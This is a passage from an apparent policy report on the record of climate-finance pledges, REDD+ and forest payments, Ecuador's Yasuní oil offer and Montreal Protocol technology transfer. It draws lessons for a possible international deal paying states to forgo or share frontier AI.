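### How much arrived

The figures below are in billions of dollars and come from the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑2022* and its later data. The totals include a few billion dollars of export credits. The first two totals are not comparable with the rest because the method changed.

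| Year | Public finance | Private finance mobilised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 37.9 | 12.8 | 52.4 |
| 2014 | 43.5 | 16.7 | 61.8 |
| 2015 | 42.1 | No data | No data |
| 2016 | 46.9 | 10.1 | 58.5 |
| 2017 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 71.6 |
| 2018 | 62.5 | 14.7 | 79.9 |
| 2019 | 63.4 | 14.4 | 80.4 |
| 2020 | 68.4 | 13.1 | 83.3 |
| 2021 | 73.1 | 14.4 | 89.6 |
| 2022 | 91.6 | 21.9 | 115.9 |
| 2023 | About 104 | 22.9 | 132.8 |
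| 2024 | 101.6 | 30.5 | 136.7 |

Donors admitted only in October 2021, a week before that year's climate conference, that they would miss the deadline. Even then, they estimated they had raised $88 billion to $90 billion for 2020, according to Carbon Brief's *Why climate finance flows are falling short of $100bn pledge*. That estimate was about $5 billion to $7 billion too high.

The total then jumped by $26.3 billion in 2022. Gabbatiss (2025), in *Seven charts showing how the $100bn climate-finance goal was met*, attributes half of the increase to development banks such as the World Bank. Much of the rest came from private investment and from the United States, which more than tripled its direct climate aid in Joe Biden's second year as president.

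Without private finance, donors would have missed the $100 billion goal in 2022 and met it for the first time in 2023. In 2024 public finance fell by 2.6% while private finance rose by a third, according to BSS's *Rich nations topped $100 bn climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024*. Eurodad, a debt campaign group, objects in *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans* that donors are meeting the goal without giving more directly from their own budgets. Donors can answer that the 2009 promise always allowed private finance to count.

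The dispute over loans involves more money. Loans made up 73% of public climate finance in 2023 and 67% in 2024, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026), and the OECD counts them at face value. If a donor lends $100 million for ten years at 2% interest to a borrower who would have paid 7% on the market, the repayments are worth about $65 million today at the market rate. The donor has in effect given away $35 million, which economists call the loan's grant equivalent. A $100 million loan at the market rate has a grant equivalent of zero but still adds $100 million to the official total. Nearly a fifth of Japan's climate loans in 2021 and 2022 were on market terms. India, the largest recipient in those years, got $14.1 billion, nearly all as loans, and 46% of its total went to urban metro and rail lines.

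Oxfam Aotearoa's *Rich countries exaggerating "true value" of climate finance by around $100 billion* (2026) puts the real value of climate finance in 2024 at $33 billion to $45 billion. Oxfam counts loans at their grant equivalent and marks down projects whose climate benefits it thinks donors have exaggerated. Its estimate for 2022 was $28 billion to $35 billion, so the money seems to have grown even by the strictest of these counts.

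For a third estimate, *The Climate Finance Files* (Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz, 2026) matched donors' commitments to recorded payments. It could trace $60.4 billion for 2024, compared with $101.6 billion of public finance in the official statistics. Of the $41 billion difference, $11.9 billion did not appear in the donors' own project records. The other $29.2 billion is the amount by which donors' new commitments exceeded their payments that year. Roughly half of that should still arrive, because large projects take years to build.

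Donors had also agreed that climate finance should be "new and additional", without defining the phrase. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, compared the $94.2 billion of climate finance from governments in 2022 with the $67.2 billion growth in all aid since 2009. It concluded that the remaining $27 billion must have come from existing aid. Some of this was existing aid relabeled as climate finance, and some was moved from other work, such as health or education. Joe Thwaites of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, points out that moving aid can be worthwhile if, for example, the donor stops funding fossil fuels and funds clean energy instead.

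These disagreements stem from the pledge itself. *Rebooting a failed promise of climate finance* (2021) argues that because the pledge never specified what could count, nobody can know whether donors kept it. For a government deciding whether a deal is worth joining, the side payment (P in the participation condition) is the grant equivalent of what it receives beyond the aid it would have got anyway. Oxfam's method comes closest to measuring this, but its deduction for weak climate benefits doesn't belong in P, because a cheap loan for a railway is worth just as much to the borrower whether or not the railway cuts emissions.

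### A larger goal and smaller pledges

The parties agreed on a successor at the 2024 Conference of the Parties (COP29) in Baku. The goal is for climate finance for developing countries to reach at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". The decision also calls on "all actors" to raise total finance from all sources to at least $1.3 trillion a year. Again, the decision does not assign any country a share.

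The new goal is easier to reach than it looks, because all of the development banks' climate finance now counts towards it. Previously the OECD left out the part that it attributed to developing countries' own stakes in the banks. The OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑2024* puts that part at $20.8 billion in 2024. Adding it brings the 2024 total to nearly $158 billion, more than half of the new goal, without any donor paying more. The $1.3 trillion is much further away. *The Roadmap to $1.3 Trillion in Climate Finance* (Silverwood-Cope, 2026) cites an estimate that only about $200 billion reached developing countries in 2025, though gaps in the data probably make this figure too low.

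India objected as soon as the president of the Baku conference declared the $300 billion goal adopted. Its delegate, Chandni Raina, called the amount "a paltry sum" and the document an "optical illusion", and complained that India had asked to speak before the decision and been ignored. More broadly, India argued that the goal blurred who was responsible for paying, but the decision stood.

At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, the parties added a goal of tripling finance for adaptation, which means preparing for the effects of climate change (Carbon Brief's *COP30* (2025)). The deadline is 2035, but the parties did not agree on a dollar figure. Tripling the earlier goal, which was to double adaptation finance to about $40 billion by 2025, would give $120 billion, while tripling the $34.7 billion that Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in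 2024* reports for 2024 would give only $104 billion. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned that even a tripling would cover less than a third of what vulnerable countries need, according to Global Issues' *COP31* (2026).

Meanwhile, donors were promising less. Most of their multi-year pledges expired in 2025, and by November 2026 only five countries had made new ones, according to *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026). The new pledges add up to $11.7 billion a year, down from around $40 billion. Britain is the only major donor among the five, and it is halving its climate finance. Germany, France and Japan had not announced new pledges.

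Payments have continued despite the missing pledges. The EU and its members provided €32.3 billion of public climate finance in 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Council publishes 2025 international climate finance figures* (2026). But a recipient cannot plan a power grid around money that nobody has yet promised. Rivera and colleagues also calculate that 64% of direct government finance in 2024 came from countries that have since cut their aid budgets or plan to.

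The United States has gone furthest in abandoning its commitments. In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement for the second time, and it took effect a year later. In early 2025 his administration cancelled $4 billion in outstanding US pledges to the Green Climate Fund. Part of that money made up almost a quarter of the roughly $12.8 billion that all donors had pledged for 2024–2027. In March 2025 the administration left the board of a new fund for countries hit by climate disasters, to which the United States had pledged $17.5 million, and pulled out of partnerships to help Indonesia, South Africa and Vietnam move away from coal. In January 2026 it announced that the country would leave the climate convention itself and the Green Climate Fund.

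The United States has ended almost all of its direct climate aid, but about three-quarters of American climate finance in 2021 and 2022 came through multilateral channels, mainly the development banks. The country has kept its stakes in those banks, so some of the money attributed to it will continue.

### The failure in Antalya

COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026, two days late and without adopting its main political text. The draft, known as the Antalya Pact, restated the aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C and set a target for electricity to supply 35% of the world's final energy use by 2035. It did not mention a transition away from fossil fuels.

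The EU refused because of that omission. It rejected the text in the final hours, along with Britain and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, give a different account. They write for the Third World Network, which is close to developing-country negotiators, and rely partly on unnamed sources. They report that the EU threatened to walk out unless the pact mentioned fossil fuels, and claimed that 130 countries supported this demand, while negotiating groups representing more than 100 developing countries did not. Fewer than 200 countries are parties to the convention, so one of these numbers must be wrong. Many developing countries said at the close that they would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance. Some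 also thought it hypocritical of Europeans to demand an end to fossil fuels while buying gas from Africa.

Independent reporters spread the blame more widely. Carbon Brief reports that the pact lacked clear language on fossil fuels or more climate finance, and that many developing countries criticised the lack of progress on money, including the failure to decide on the $120 billion for adaptation. Das (2026), in *COP31 ends with no major deal*, sees widening divisions over fossil fuels, finance and historical responsibility.

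On this evidence, finance did not directly cause the pact to fail, since most of the governments that complained most strongly about money were willing to sign. It may have contributed indirectly, because the EU was asking countries that depend on coal, oil and gas to accept language that could hurt their economies when donors had little new money to offer them. This indirect effect is an inference, and some oil exporters would probably have refused any amount the EU could pay.

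The conference still reached decisions on smaller matters. *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (Stiell, 2026) lists progress on a work programme for climate finance and a statement on the importance of grants for adaptation in the most vulnerable countries. Stiell heads the UN's climate office and has an interest in showing that the process works. Chatterjee and Kung report that the parties could not agree on their guidance to the Global Environment Facility.

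### Did the broken promises cost anything?

Nearly all developing countries remain in the Paris Agreement despite problems with the climate finance pledges. The country that left was a donor.

This is weaker evidence for the pledges than it seems, because the agreement, like the climate convention before it, requires so little. Each government writes its own climate plan and faces no penalty for failing to meet it. In terms of the participation condition, a country chooses its own C, so it can join even if P turns out to be close to zero.

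If late and missing money did harm, the harm is more likely to show in what countries promise to do. Many developing countries follow the logic of the convention's contingency clause in their plans, setting one target they will meet on their own and a stricter one that depends on outside help. Indonesia's 2022 plan promises emissions about 32% below its projected level for 2030, or 43% with international support. UNEP estimated in 2024 that the world would warm by 2.8°C if countries met only their unconditional targets and by 2.6°C if they also met the conditional ones. The 0.2°C difference is a rough limit on the extra warming if donors paid nothing and every country did exactly as it had said.

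However, countries do not always stick to the conditions they attach to their targets. In 2022 India set a target of getting half of its power capacity from sources other than fossil fuels by 2030, with the help of technology transfer and cheap international finance. It met the target in 2025, five years early, while its delegates were still complaining that the finance was inadequate. India had borrowed heavily from donors, but the falling price of solar power probably mattered more. According to Stiell's statement, more than 90% of new renewable power projects cost less than their fossil-fuel equivalents. As the cost of complying falls, so does the payment a country needs. A conditional target may also be partly a bargaining position, since a government that admitted it would act anyway would weaken its claim to be paid.

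Most of the evidence that the missed deadline did harm is testimony. *Rich nations met $100 bn climate finance goal two years late* (Legendre and Perry, 2024) reports that it eroded trust in the negotiations. *Surpassing $100 billion in climate finance requires stronger whole-of-government diplomacy* (E3G, 2021) argued that it gave countries like China an easier excuse for not cutting emissions. But China might have built the same coal plants even if the money had come on time.

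It would be hard to test whether the missed 2020 deadline led developing countries to set weaker climate targets, because donors missed it for all of them at once and left no unaffected group for comparison. A researcher could compare countries that received more money with countries that received less, but donors favour middle-income countries that can manage large projects, and those countries might have set stricter targets anyway. The effect is plausible but unproven, and it could be small.

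### Promises of future AI benefits

A promise by leading AI states to share the gains from AI would resemble the $100 billion goal more than the Multilateral Fund. Companies would not yet have earned the money, and the governments making the promise might be out of office before it fell due. Delivery would also be easy to overstate. Suppose a group of states promises $10 billion a year in "AI benefits" and reports full delivery. The total might consist of $5 billion in cloud credits at list price, $3 billion in data centres that companies would have built anyway, $1 billion in relabelled aid and $1 billion in new cash. If the credits are worth $2 billion more than the computing recipients would have bought elsewhere, the side payment is $3 billion, including the new cash.

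Governments that remember the climate pledges will discount a promise of future benefits. By Oxfam's estimate, climate finance in 2024 was worth between a quarter and a third of the reported sum. The invented country that could expect $40 billion from racing to build AI would have accepted a guaranteed $50 billion to stop. At Oxfam's ratio, it would value a promise of $50 billion at only $12 billion to $16 billion, and would keep racing. An AI agreement that relied on future benefits would need to set each payer's share of the money, define what counts as payment, and deliver a good part of the money before recipients gave anything up. A vaguer promise might still attract many members, as it did in Paris, if the agreement required very little of them.

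## Whether countries can be paid to leave forests standing and oil in the ground

Most climate finance pays for things a donor can visit, such as a metro line or a solar farm. A few schemes instead pay a government to leave a forest or an oil field alone. These schemes are the closest environmental equivalent to paying a state not to build frontier AI.

Most of the experience with such payments comes from REDD+, which stands for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation (the plus sign covers conservation, better forest management and regrowth). Papua New Guinea and Costa Rica proposed the idea at the 2005 climate talks, and Norway has been its largest funder. Ecuador asked for similar payments to leave oil in the ground and collected 0.37% of the sum it wanted.

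### The REDD+ formula

A REDD+ payment follows a simple rule:

payment = price × (reference level − actual emissions)

The reference level is an estimate of the emissions that deforestation would have caused without the payment. If the reference level is 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and the country emits 80 million, a donor paying $5 a tonne owes $100 million for the difference of 20 million tonnes.

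Satellites measure actual clearing fairly well, but nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the payments, which the reference level is meant to estimate. Suppose beef prices fell and emissions would have dropped to 85 million tonnes anyway. The country then made a real cut of only 5 million tonnes, and the donor paid $20 per tonne. If emissions would have dropped to 80 million anyway, the donor paid $100 million for no reduction. With an inflated reference level of 120 million, a country could let its emissions rise from 80 million to 100 million and still collect $100 million.

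A reduction in deforestation is additional if it would not have happened without the payment. Even an additional reduction may achieve little if loggers or ranchers move to land that the deal doesn't cover, which is called leakage. The reduction also may not be permanent, since a forest that survives this year can burn or be cut down five years later, after the donor has paid.

Many countries base the reference level on past deforestation, which is hard to fake, but this means that reducing deforestation now lowers the credit a country can earn later. Brazil's Amazon Fund has used a ten-year average, recalculated every five years. A tonne saved in 2007 earned credit for that year but lowered the averages that applied from 2011 to 2020 by a tenth of a tonne each year. If donors had paid $5 for every tonne, Brazil would have lost the $5 it earned for 2007 over those ten years. Countries can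 instead base the reference level on a forecast of future clearing, but whoever writes the forecast can gain by predicting too much.

### Norway's three agreements

Norway's largest deals were with Brazil, Guyana and Indonesia.

| | Brazil (2008) | Guyana (2009) | Indonesia (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised | Up to $1 billion | Up to $250 million | Up to $1 billion |
| Paid | About $1.2 billion by 2018 | A little over $200 million | Nothing for results before 2021; $56 million in 2022 under a new deal |
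| Trigger | Amazon deforestation below a ten-year average | Deforestation below a negotiated rate | Policy reforms, then verified emission cuts |
| Deforestation before | 27,800 km² in 2004, 12,900 km² in 2008 | About 0.03% of forest a year | About 4,500 km² a year around 2010 |
| Deforestation after | 4,600 km² in 2012, 7,500 km² in 2018 | 0.05–0.08% a year | 10,900 km² in 2014–15, 1,150 km² in 2019–20 |
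| Breakdown | Norway suspended payments in 2019 | Payments for results ended after 2015 | Indonesia withdrew in 2021 |

More than half of the fall in deforestation in Brazil, whose results look the most impressive, came before the Amazon Fund existed. The government had introduced satellite alerts and tougher policing from 2004. The fund then rewarded a policy Brazil had already chosen, and paid little for it. In 2009 deforestation was about 12,000 km² below the reference level. At the fund's rate of 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare and $5 a tonne, that year's reduction alone was worth $2.2 billion, more than Norway has paid in total.

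The arrangement broke down in 2019, when President Jair Bolsonaro's new administration abolished the committees that oversaw the fund, and Norway and Germany stopped paying. Bolsonaro suggested that Germany use its money to reforest its own land. By 2021 annual deforestation had reached 13,000 km². Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva revived the fund when he returned to office in January 2023, Norway resumed payments later that year, and by 2025 deforestation was below 6,000 km². The payments were not enough to persuade Bolsonaro to continue a policy he disliked, but they may have helped Lula, who supported it, to restore it.

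Guyana had hardly any deforestation to reduce, so a reference level based on its historical average would have earned it almost nothing, while countries that had cleared their forests quickly could be paid for slowing down. Norway and Guyana therefore set the level at 0.275% a year, halfway between Guyana's own rate and the average for developing countries. Deforestation then roughly doubled, mainly because of gold mining. Norway kept paying, but a second rule reduced the payments as the rate rose past about 0.056% and stopped them at 0.1%.

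Indonesia agreed to suspend new licences for plantations and logging in primary forest and peatland, and did so in 2011. Norway agreed to pay once independent checks confirmed lower emissions. The two sides took until 2019 to agree on a first payment, $56 million for 11.2 million tonnes of emissions avoided in 2016–17. This safeguard against paying for nothing delayed the money so long that Indonesia ended the agreement in September 2021, citing the missing payment. Norway paid the following year, under a new agreement.

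### What the payments changed

Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt (2019), in *Evidence that a national REDD+ program reduces tree cover loss and carbon emissions*, estimated how much tree cover Guyana would have lost without Norway's money. They compared Guyana with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other countries whose earlier forest loss resembled Guyana's. From 2010 to 2015 Guyana lost 35% less tree cover than the synthetic control, avoiding 12.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. So the payments may have worked even though clearing increased. But Norway paid a little over $200 million, or roughly $16 a tonne, which was three times the agreed price, and tree loss increased after the payments ended. The estimate also covers only one country and depends on how well the others represent it during a gold boom.

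In *Carbon emissions reductions from Indonesia's moratorium on forest concessions*, Groom, Palmer and Sileci (2022) compared forest inside and outside the areas protected by Indonesia's licensing ban, before and after it began. Dryland forest inside kept at most 0.65% more cover, and they found no effect in the carbon-rich peat forests. Because the area was so large, the small difference still added up to 68 to 87 million tonnes of avoided emissions by 2018. At Norway's price, that would have been worth $339 million to $435 million. The study measures the ban's effect, but Indonesia might have imposed some version of the ban without Norway's offer.

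The evidence is less favourable for individual projects, which sell credits to companies. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) examined 26 of these projects in six countries, comparing each with a synthetic control built from similar land nearby or elsewhere in the country. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. For the 18 with enough information, the developers' forecasts implied up to 89 million credits by 2020, of which about 5.4 million (6%) matched real reductions. Verra, the organisation that certifies most such credits, objected that the control areas did not face the same threats as the projects.

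A project can reduce deforestation and still claim too many credits. In a more favourable study, Guizar-Coutiño, Jones and colleagues (2022) matched patches of forest in 40 projects with similar patches outside, and found 47% less deforestation in the projects' first five years. Suppose a developer forecasts the loss of 1,000 hectares a year, similar land loses 200, and the project loses 106. The project has cut deforestation by 47%, saving 94 hectares, but it can claim credits for 894 because the forecast was 800 hectares too high.

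Payments work where researchers can observe the baseline directly. In *Cash for carbon* (2017), Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues randomly chose 60 of 121 Ugandan villages and offered forest owners there about $28 a hectare each year not to cut trees. Over two years, tree cover fell by 4.2% in those villages and by 9.1% in the others, with no sign that owners had moved their clearing to nearby land. A fund for states cannot copy this design because there are too few states and each would know which group it was in.

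### Paying for every standing hectare

Brazil's newer scheme, the Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF), uses no reference level. Lula launched it at the Belém climate conference in November 2025, and it is meant to pay about $4 a year for each hectare of tropical forest still standing. A country loses the payment on at least 100 hectares for every hectare it clears. At the minimum deduction, a country with 10 million hectares that clears 20,000 receives $4 × (10 million − 2 million) = $32 million. If it clears only 10,000, it receives $36 million.

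A government cannot raise this payment by threatening to cut trees, because the payment doesn't depend on a forecast of deforestation. As a result, though, nearly all the money goes to forest that nobody was about to cut. The reward for sparing one more hectare is $400, which a rancher may not consider enough, and it goes to the government first.

Rich governments would lend the facility an initial sum, and private investors would lend about four times as much. The facility would invest all of it in bonds that pay more interest than it owes its lenders, and forest countries would receive the difference. The original plan was for $125 billion, but organisers now propose $50 billion for the first stage, according to Carbon Brief's *Forest funding pledges fall short* (2026). If returns shrink in proportion, that would cover $4 a hectare on two-fifths of the area, or $1.60 on all of it.

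By 12 November 2026, the Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF) had pledges of $7.8 billion towards the $10 billion in public and philanthropic money it wanted to raise in 2026. The EU and 66 countries with around 90% of the world's rainforests had endorsed it. Britain had announced a £400 million loan in September (World Resources Institute, *UK Invests in Tropical Forest Forever Facility, Boosting Momentum*, 2026), but a summit of forest leaders in Antalya raised only $88 million in new money, all from philanthropies. Canada then promised up to C$560 million over four years (EconoTimes, *Canada Commits Up to C$560 Million to Tropical Forest Facility*, 2026), which would still leave a gap of about $1.8 billion.

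Some of the pledges also depend on other contributions. Norway will lend up to $3 billion, but only if the total reaches $10 billion by the end of December. Its loan also can't exceed a fifth of whatever is raised, which would be $2 billion on a total of $10 billion. Indonesia will invest $1 billion once Brazil pays in its own share, and its representative said the country had been waiting for Lula's re-election. Both pledges seem to be part of the $7.8 billion, so about half of that sum might never be paid.

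BusinessGreen's *The Tropical Forest Forever Facility turns one, and is billions short* (2026) reports that the facility has a board, an interim charter and a home at the World Bank, but not enough money. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, acknowledged that payments would take some time to reach forest countries. *The Clock is Ticking for TFFF* (2026), by the campaign group Global Forest Coalition, credits Lula's victory with saving the scheme for now but objects to its reliance on private investors and on debt from developing countries. The reliance on investors also matters for compensation, because a country would bear the cost of protecting its forest every year while its income would depend on bond markets.

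### Ecuador's offer

Three oil fields, Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini (ITT), lie under Yasuní National Park in the Ecuadorian Amazon. The park is one of the most biologically diverse places in the world and is home to Indigenous groups who avoid all contact with outsiders. In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered at the United Nations to leave the ITT oil in the ground. The fields held about 846 million barrels, a fifth of the country's reserves. In return Correa asked other countries for at least $3.6 billion, half of the income Ecuador would lose, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity.

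Ecuador was to contribute the other half itself. At 2007 prices the oil was worth $7.2 billion, so donors would have paid about $4.26 a barrel. Burning the oil would have released 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so donors would have paid just under $9 for each tonne avoided.

In August 2010 Ecuador and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) set up a trust fund that would invest contributions in renewable energy and spend the income from those projects on conservation and social programmes. Ecuador kept control of the spending because its government held three of the six votes on the steering committee and the government's chair could break a tie (Mongabay, *An Analysis of the Historic Yasuní Fund Agreement*, 2010).

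Under UNDP's *Standard Administrative Arrangement (SAA) for the Ecuador Yasuni ITT Trust Fund*, each substantial contributor received a certificate as a guarantee for the amount it had paid. The certificate earned no interest and never expired. If Ecuador started looking for oil in the ITT fields, it would owe the holder the face value. The committee later set the minimum contribution for a certificate at $50,000, so smaller donors had no such claim.

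This was a real attempt to solve the commitment problem, but the penalty would have shrunk over time. If Ecuador had received $100 million and drilled twenty years later, repaying it would have cost the equivalent of only $38 million at the start, at 5% interest. Mongabay's analysis also found it unclear whether Ecuador would have to return money it had already spent. The certificate also didn't prevent leakage. While asking for payment to protect ITT, the government was discussing drilling in neighbouring Block 31 and planned to offer at least ten new oil concessions elsewhere in the Amazon.

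### Where the money went

Ecuador had said it would return the contributions if they did not reach $100 million by the end of 2011. By then the UN fund had received about $2.6 million. The campaign continued because the government used a broader count. According to UNDP's *2012 Annual Report of the Ecuador Yasuní ITT Trust Fund* (2013), Ecuador's negotiators told the steering committee in August 2012 that they had "mobilised" over $117 million. Of this, $5.45 million was in the bank, $61 million was in commitments, and nearly $51 million was technical cooperation that would never pass through the fund. That November newspapers reported that the initiative had raised $300 million. By the end of the year the fund had received a total of $6.5 million.

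Correa cancelled the plan in August 2013. Ecuador Times (2013) reported that the UN fund and a smaller national one together held $13.3 million, and the fundraising campaign had cost $7.3 million. Correa called the initiative "ahead of the times" and blamed the international community.

UNDP's *Ecuador Yasuni Capital Window* gives the fund's accounts to the end of 2014. Italy had paid in the most, $3.9 million, as the first instalment of a deal to turn about $44 million of Ecuador's debt into contributions. Spain, Luxembourg and the Belgian region of Wallonia had each given between $1.2 million and $1.4 million. None of the money had gone to projects, which made refunds easy, and contributors had already got $8.6 million back. The certificates were therefore never tested in the difficult case, in which a government has spent the money and then decides to drill.

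### Why Germany refused

A German contribution could have changed the outcome. Germany's parliament declared support for the plan in 2008, but after a change of government the new development minister, Dirk Niebel, declined to pay, according to the World Rainforest Movement, a campaign group.

Minister Niebel's reasons, according to a letter reported by Energia.gr, were that Ecuador had not made clear how it would guarantee permanence, that no other donor had come forward, and that REDD+ might work better. The Ecuadorian newspaper El Comercio reports that he also doubted the certificates' financial security, since they were in effect Ecuadorian government debt and Argentina's experience showed that such debt was not the safest security. Ecuador itself had defaulted on some of its bonds in 2008.

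German officials objected most strongly to the precedent, since other countries with oil, gas or gold might ask for the same treatment. A ministry official told the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, "We don't pay for not drilling for oil." The concern was plausible, because a supporter of the plan told the broadcaster that Peru, Bolivia and Guatemala were considering similar projects. Germany instead put €34.5 million into a programme of practical measures in Ecuador.

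The distinction between paying for action and paying for inaction is less clear than the ministry suggested. Germany also donated to the Amazon Fund, which rewards Brazil for leaving trees uncut, and it has since pledged €1 billion to the TFFF. But REDD+ pays after each year's result, whereas Ecuador wanted money in advance for a promise it would have to keep forever. Niebel's point about other donors was partly self-fulfilling, because each government could wait for the others to go first.

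In *Toward a revolutionary path*, Martin and Scholz (2014) debate what went wrong. Martin blames Correa's public "Plan B", under which Ecuador negotiated with oil companies while it was still asking for contributions. That damaged donors' trust, but the offer required some version of Plan B, because donors would have had nothing to pay for if Ecuador was never going to drill. Correa had to persuade them that Ecuador would drill without their money and that no later president would drill once they had paid.

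The $3.6 billion price was also out of date. In 2013, Correa put the value of the oil at over $18 billion, so even full payment would have covered only about a fifth of it.

### The referendum and the wells

The state oil company began pumping from the ITT fields in 2016. By the national vote in August 2023, the block had 230 wells and produced about 57,000 barrels a day (Mongabay, 2024). The Constitutional Court had ruled in May that if voters chose to stop drilling, the government must shut every well by 31 August 2024 (Human Rights Watch, 2025). About 58% voted to stop, with no international payment on offer.

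The government missed the deadline. ABC News' *Ecuador's citizens voted to stop oil drilling in heart of Amazon* reports that the government asked the court for at least another five years and five months. An update to Inside Climate News' *This Country Voted to Keep Oil in the Ground. Will It Happen?* gives the government's 2024 timetable, under which the last well would close at the end of 2029 and the clean-up would last until August 2032. By August 2026 the date had slipped to 2034, according to Amnesty International's *Ecuador* (2026). The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had ordered Ecuador to close the block by March 2026.

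Juan Bay, president of the Waorani people, whose territory overlaps the park, told Mongabay (2026) that the government had closed 10 of 247 wells. Production has fallen by a larger share, from 57,000 barrels a day to about 44,000 in early 2025, according to state data cited by Human Rights Watch, and to just under 40,000 in June 2026, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Petroecuador Oil & Gas Production Reaches 370,000 BOED in June*. Since so few wells have closed, natural decline probably explains most of the drop. In September a blown fuse stopped 161 of the wells for up to three days, Silva reported in *Fuse Failure Shuts 161 Ecuador Oil Wells at Referendum-Hit ITT Block* (2026). Ecuador also plans to auction new oil areas at the end of the year, according to Amazon Watch's *Ecuador Announces Launch of New Oil Auction for End of 2026* (2026).

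At an assumed $60 a barrel, 40,000 barrels a day bring in nearly $900 million a year before costs. A poor government with a security crisis finds that revenue hard to give up, and it has already paid for the wells and roads. Leaving the oil in the ground would have been cheaper in 2007, before they were built.

### Paying states not to build AI

A fund that paid states to forgo frontier AI would face a worse version of the reference-level problem. Forest negotiators can at least calculate an average from decades of satellite images. A country that has never trained a frontier model has no record to extrapolate, and the fund would have only the government's word for its plans. If a fund offered $1 billion to any state that cancelled a national programme, a government could spend $50 million on a site, a director and an order for chips, then collect the $1 billion for cancelling. To be convincing,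 it would have to make real preparations, as Ecuador did with the oil companies, so the offer could create the programmes it was meant to prevent. Niebel's fear of precedent applies more strongly here, because any state can announce an AI programme, while only some have oil.

A flat payment on the TFFF model would remove the reward for threats. Paying 150 states without frontier developers $20 million a year each to stay under a compute limit would cost $3 billion a year. If only five of them would otherwise have tried to exceed it, the fund would spend $600 million for each state it restrained, but that state would receive only $20 million. The flat payment suits states that were unlikely to build anyway, and would mostly buy their cooperation with inspections. For the few that might seriously try to build, a fund could make larger payments for existing chips and data centres, with a cut-off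 date like the Multilateral Fund's.

Paying a state after each year of verified compliance would protect the fund better than Ecuador's certificates, but it would not bind the next government. Elections changed policy in Germany, a donor, and in Brazil, a recipient. In Ecuador, a referendum and two courts have so far failed to shut down a working oil field. The best time to pay a state is therefore before it builds, but that is also when the fund is least able to tell whether the state would have built anyway.

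## Whether technology comes with the money

Donors could offer only money to countries that left a forest standing or an oil field untouched. Countries that gave up CFCs also wanted the technology to make substitutes. Governments promised them this technology in Article 10A of the Montreal Protocol, but most of it belonged to a few large chemical companies.

### What Article 10A requires

The parties added Article 10A in London in 1990, together with the Multilateral Fund. In UNEP's text, each party must take "every practicable step" to ensure that the best available, environmentally safe substitutes and related technologies reach Article 5 countries quickly and "under fair and most favourable conditions". The article does not define fair conditions or assign anyone to judge whether a price is fair.

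Only governments and bodies such as the EU can join the treaty, so the duty under Article 10A falls on them and not on chemical companies. A company's home government can subsidise a sale or encourage the company to sell, but forcing it to sell would usually take a special law. A government whose companies refused its request for help could argue that it had taken every practicable step.

Developing countries have some leverage, because the contingency clause makes their compliance depend on technology transfer as well as finance. The parties restated this link in 1995 in *Decision VII/4* (UNEP Ozone Secretariat).

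The Multilateral Fund can pay royalties, but only to an owner who is willing to sell. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, typically for 20 years, in the countries where the owner has filed it. Even where no patent applies, a new producer may lack know-how that a company keeps secret, such as how to run the process cheaply and safely.

### India and HFC-134a

India made its own CFCs and wanted to make their replacements. The main substitute in refrigerators and car air conditioners was HFC-134a, and Indian producers tried to license the process from Western companies in the 1990s. According to a 1998 study by Jayashree Watal, who had worked on trade policy for the Indian government, one company that owned the process asked for $25 million, while Indian companies thought $2 million to $8 million would be reasonable. The owner offered instead to take a majority stake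 in a joint venture or to restrict exports of the HFC-134a made in India. The Indian producers rejected both alternatives.

India could not have relied on the fund to pay for a licence, because a single one at the asking price would have cost more than the fund had approved for the country in total. Khosla, in *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement*, reports that by about 1997 the fund had approved some $24 million for India, of which $18 million had arrived.

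Khosla, an Indian environmentalist, also writes that a company could not submit a conversion project without a technology agreement, and could not get the agreement. An expert group that met at the World Bank saw no economic case for new HFC-134a plants in developing countries that used less than 15,000 tonnes a year. By that reasoning, India should close its CFC plants and import HFC-134a instead. Khosla asked whether the treaty was meant to drive developing countries "back to the pre-industrial age".

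The two sides disagreed about what the fund was for. If it existed to get rid of CFCs at the lowest cost, paying for a small and inefficient plant made little sense, since India could comply by importing. But importing would make India dependent on a few foreign suppliers, which it had feared before it joined.

Many developing countries moved to HCFCs instead, which were cheaper. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, blames the "prohibitive rates" that patent holders asked for HFC-134a, and adds that the fund would not pay for royalties and patents. The claim about royalties and patents conflicts with the fund's written rules, though it may describe how chemical producers experienced them. When the fund paid to close CFC factories, it based the grants mainly on lost revenue and did not add the price of a licence for a replacement chemical. India got $82 million on this basis.

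An Indian company, SRF, eventually developed its own process. By early 2015 it had two plants making HFC-134a for industrial uses, according to OINDPnews' *Dymel pharmaceutical propellants acquired by SRF* (2015). It then bought DuPont's business in the purer grade used in medical inhalers, for a reported $20 million. SRF (2015) announced that the deal included the technology to set up its own plant. DuPont was preparing to spin off the division that made the propellant, so it had less reason to keep a competitor out. The refusal of the 1990s had delayed India's entry into the business by years, but India still met the 2010 deadline for giving up CFCs.

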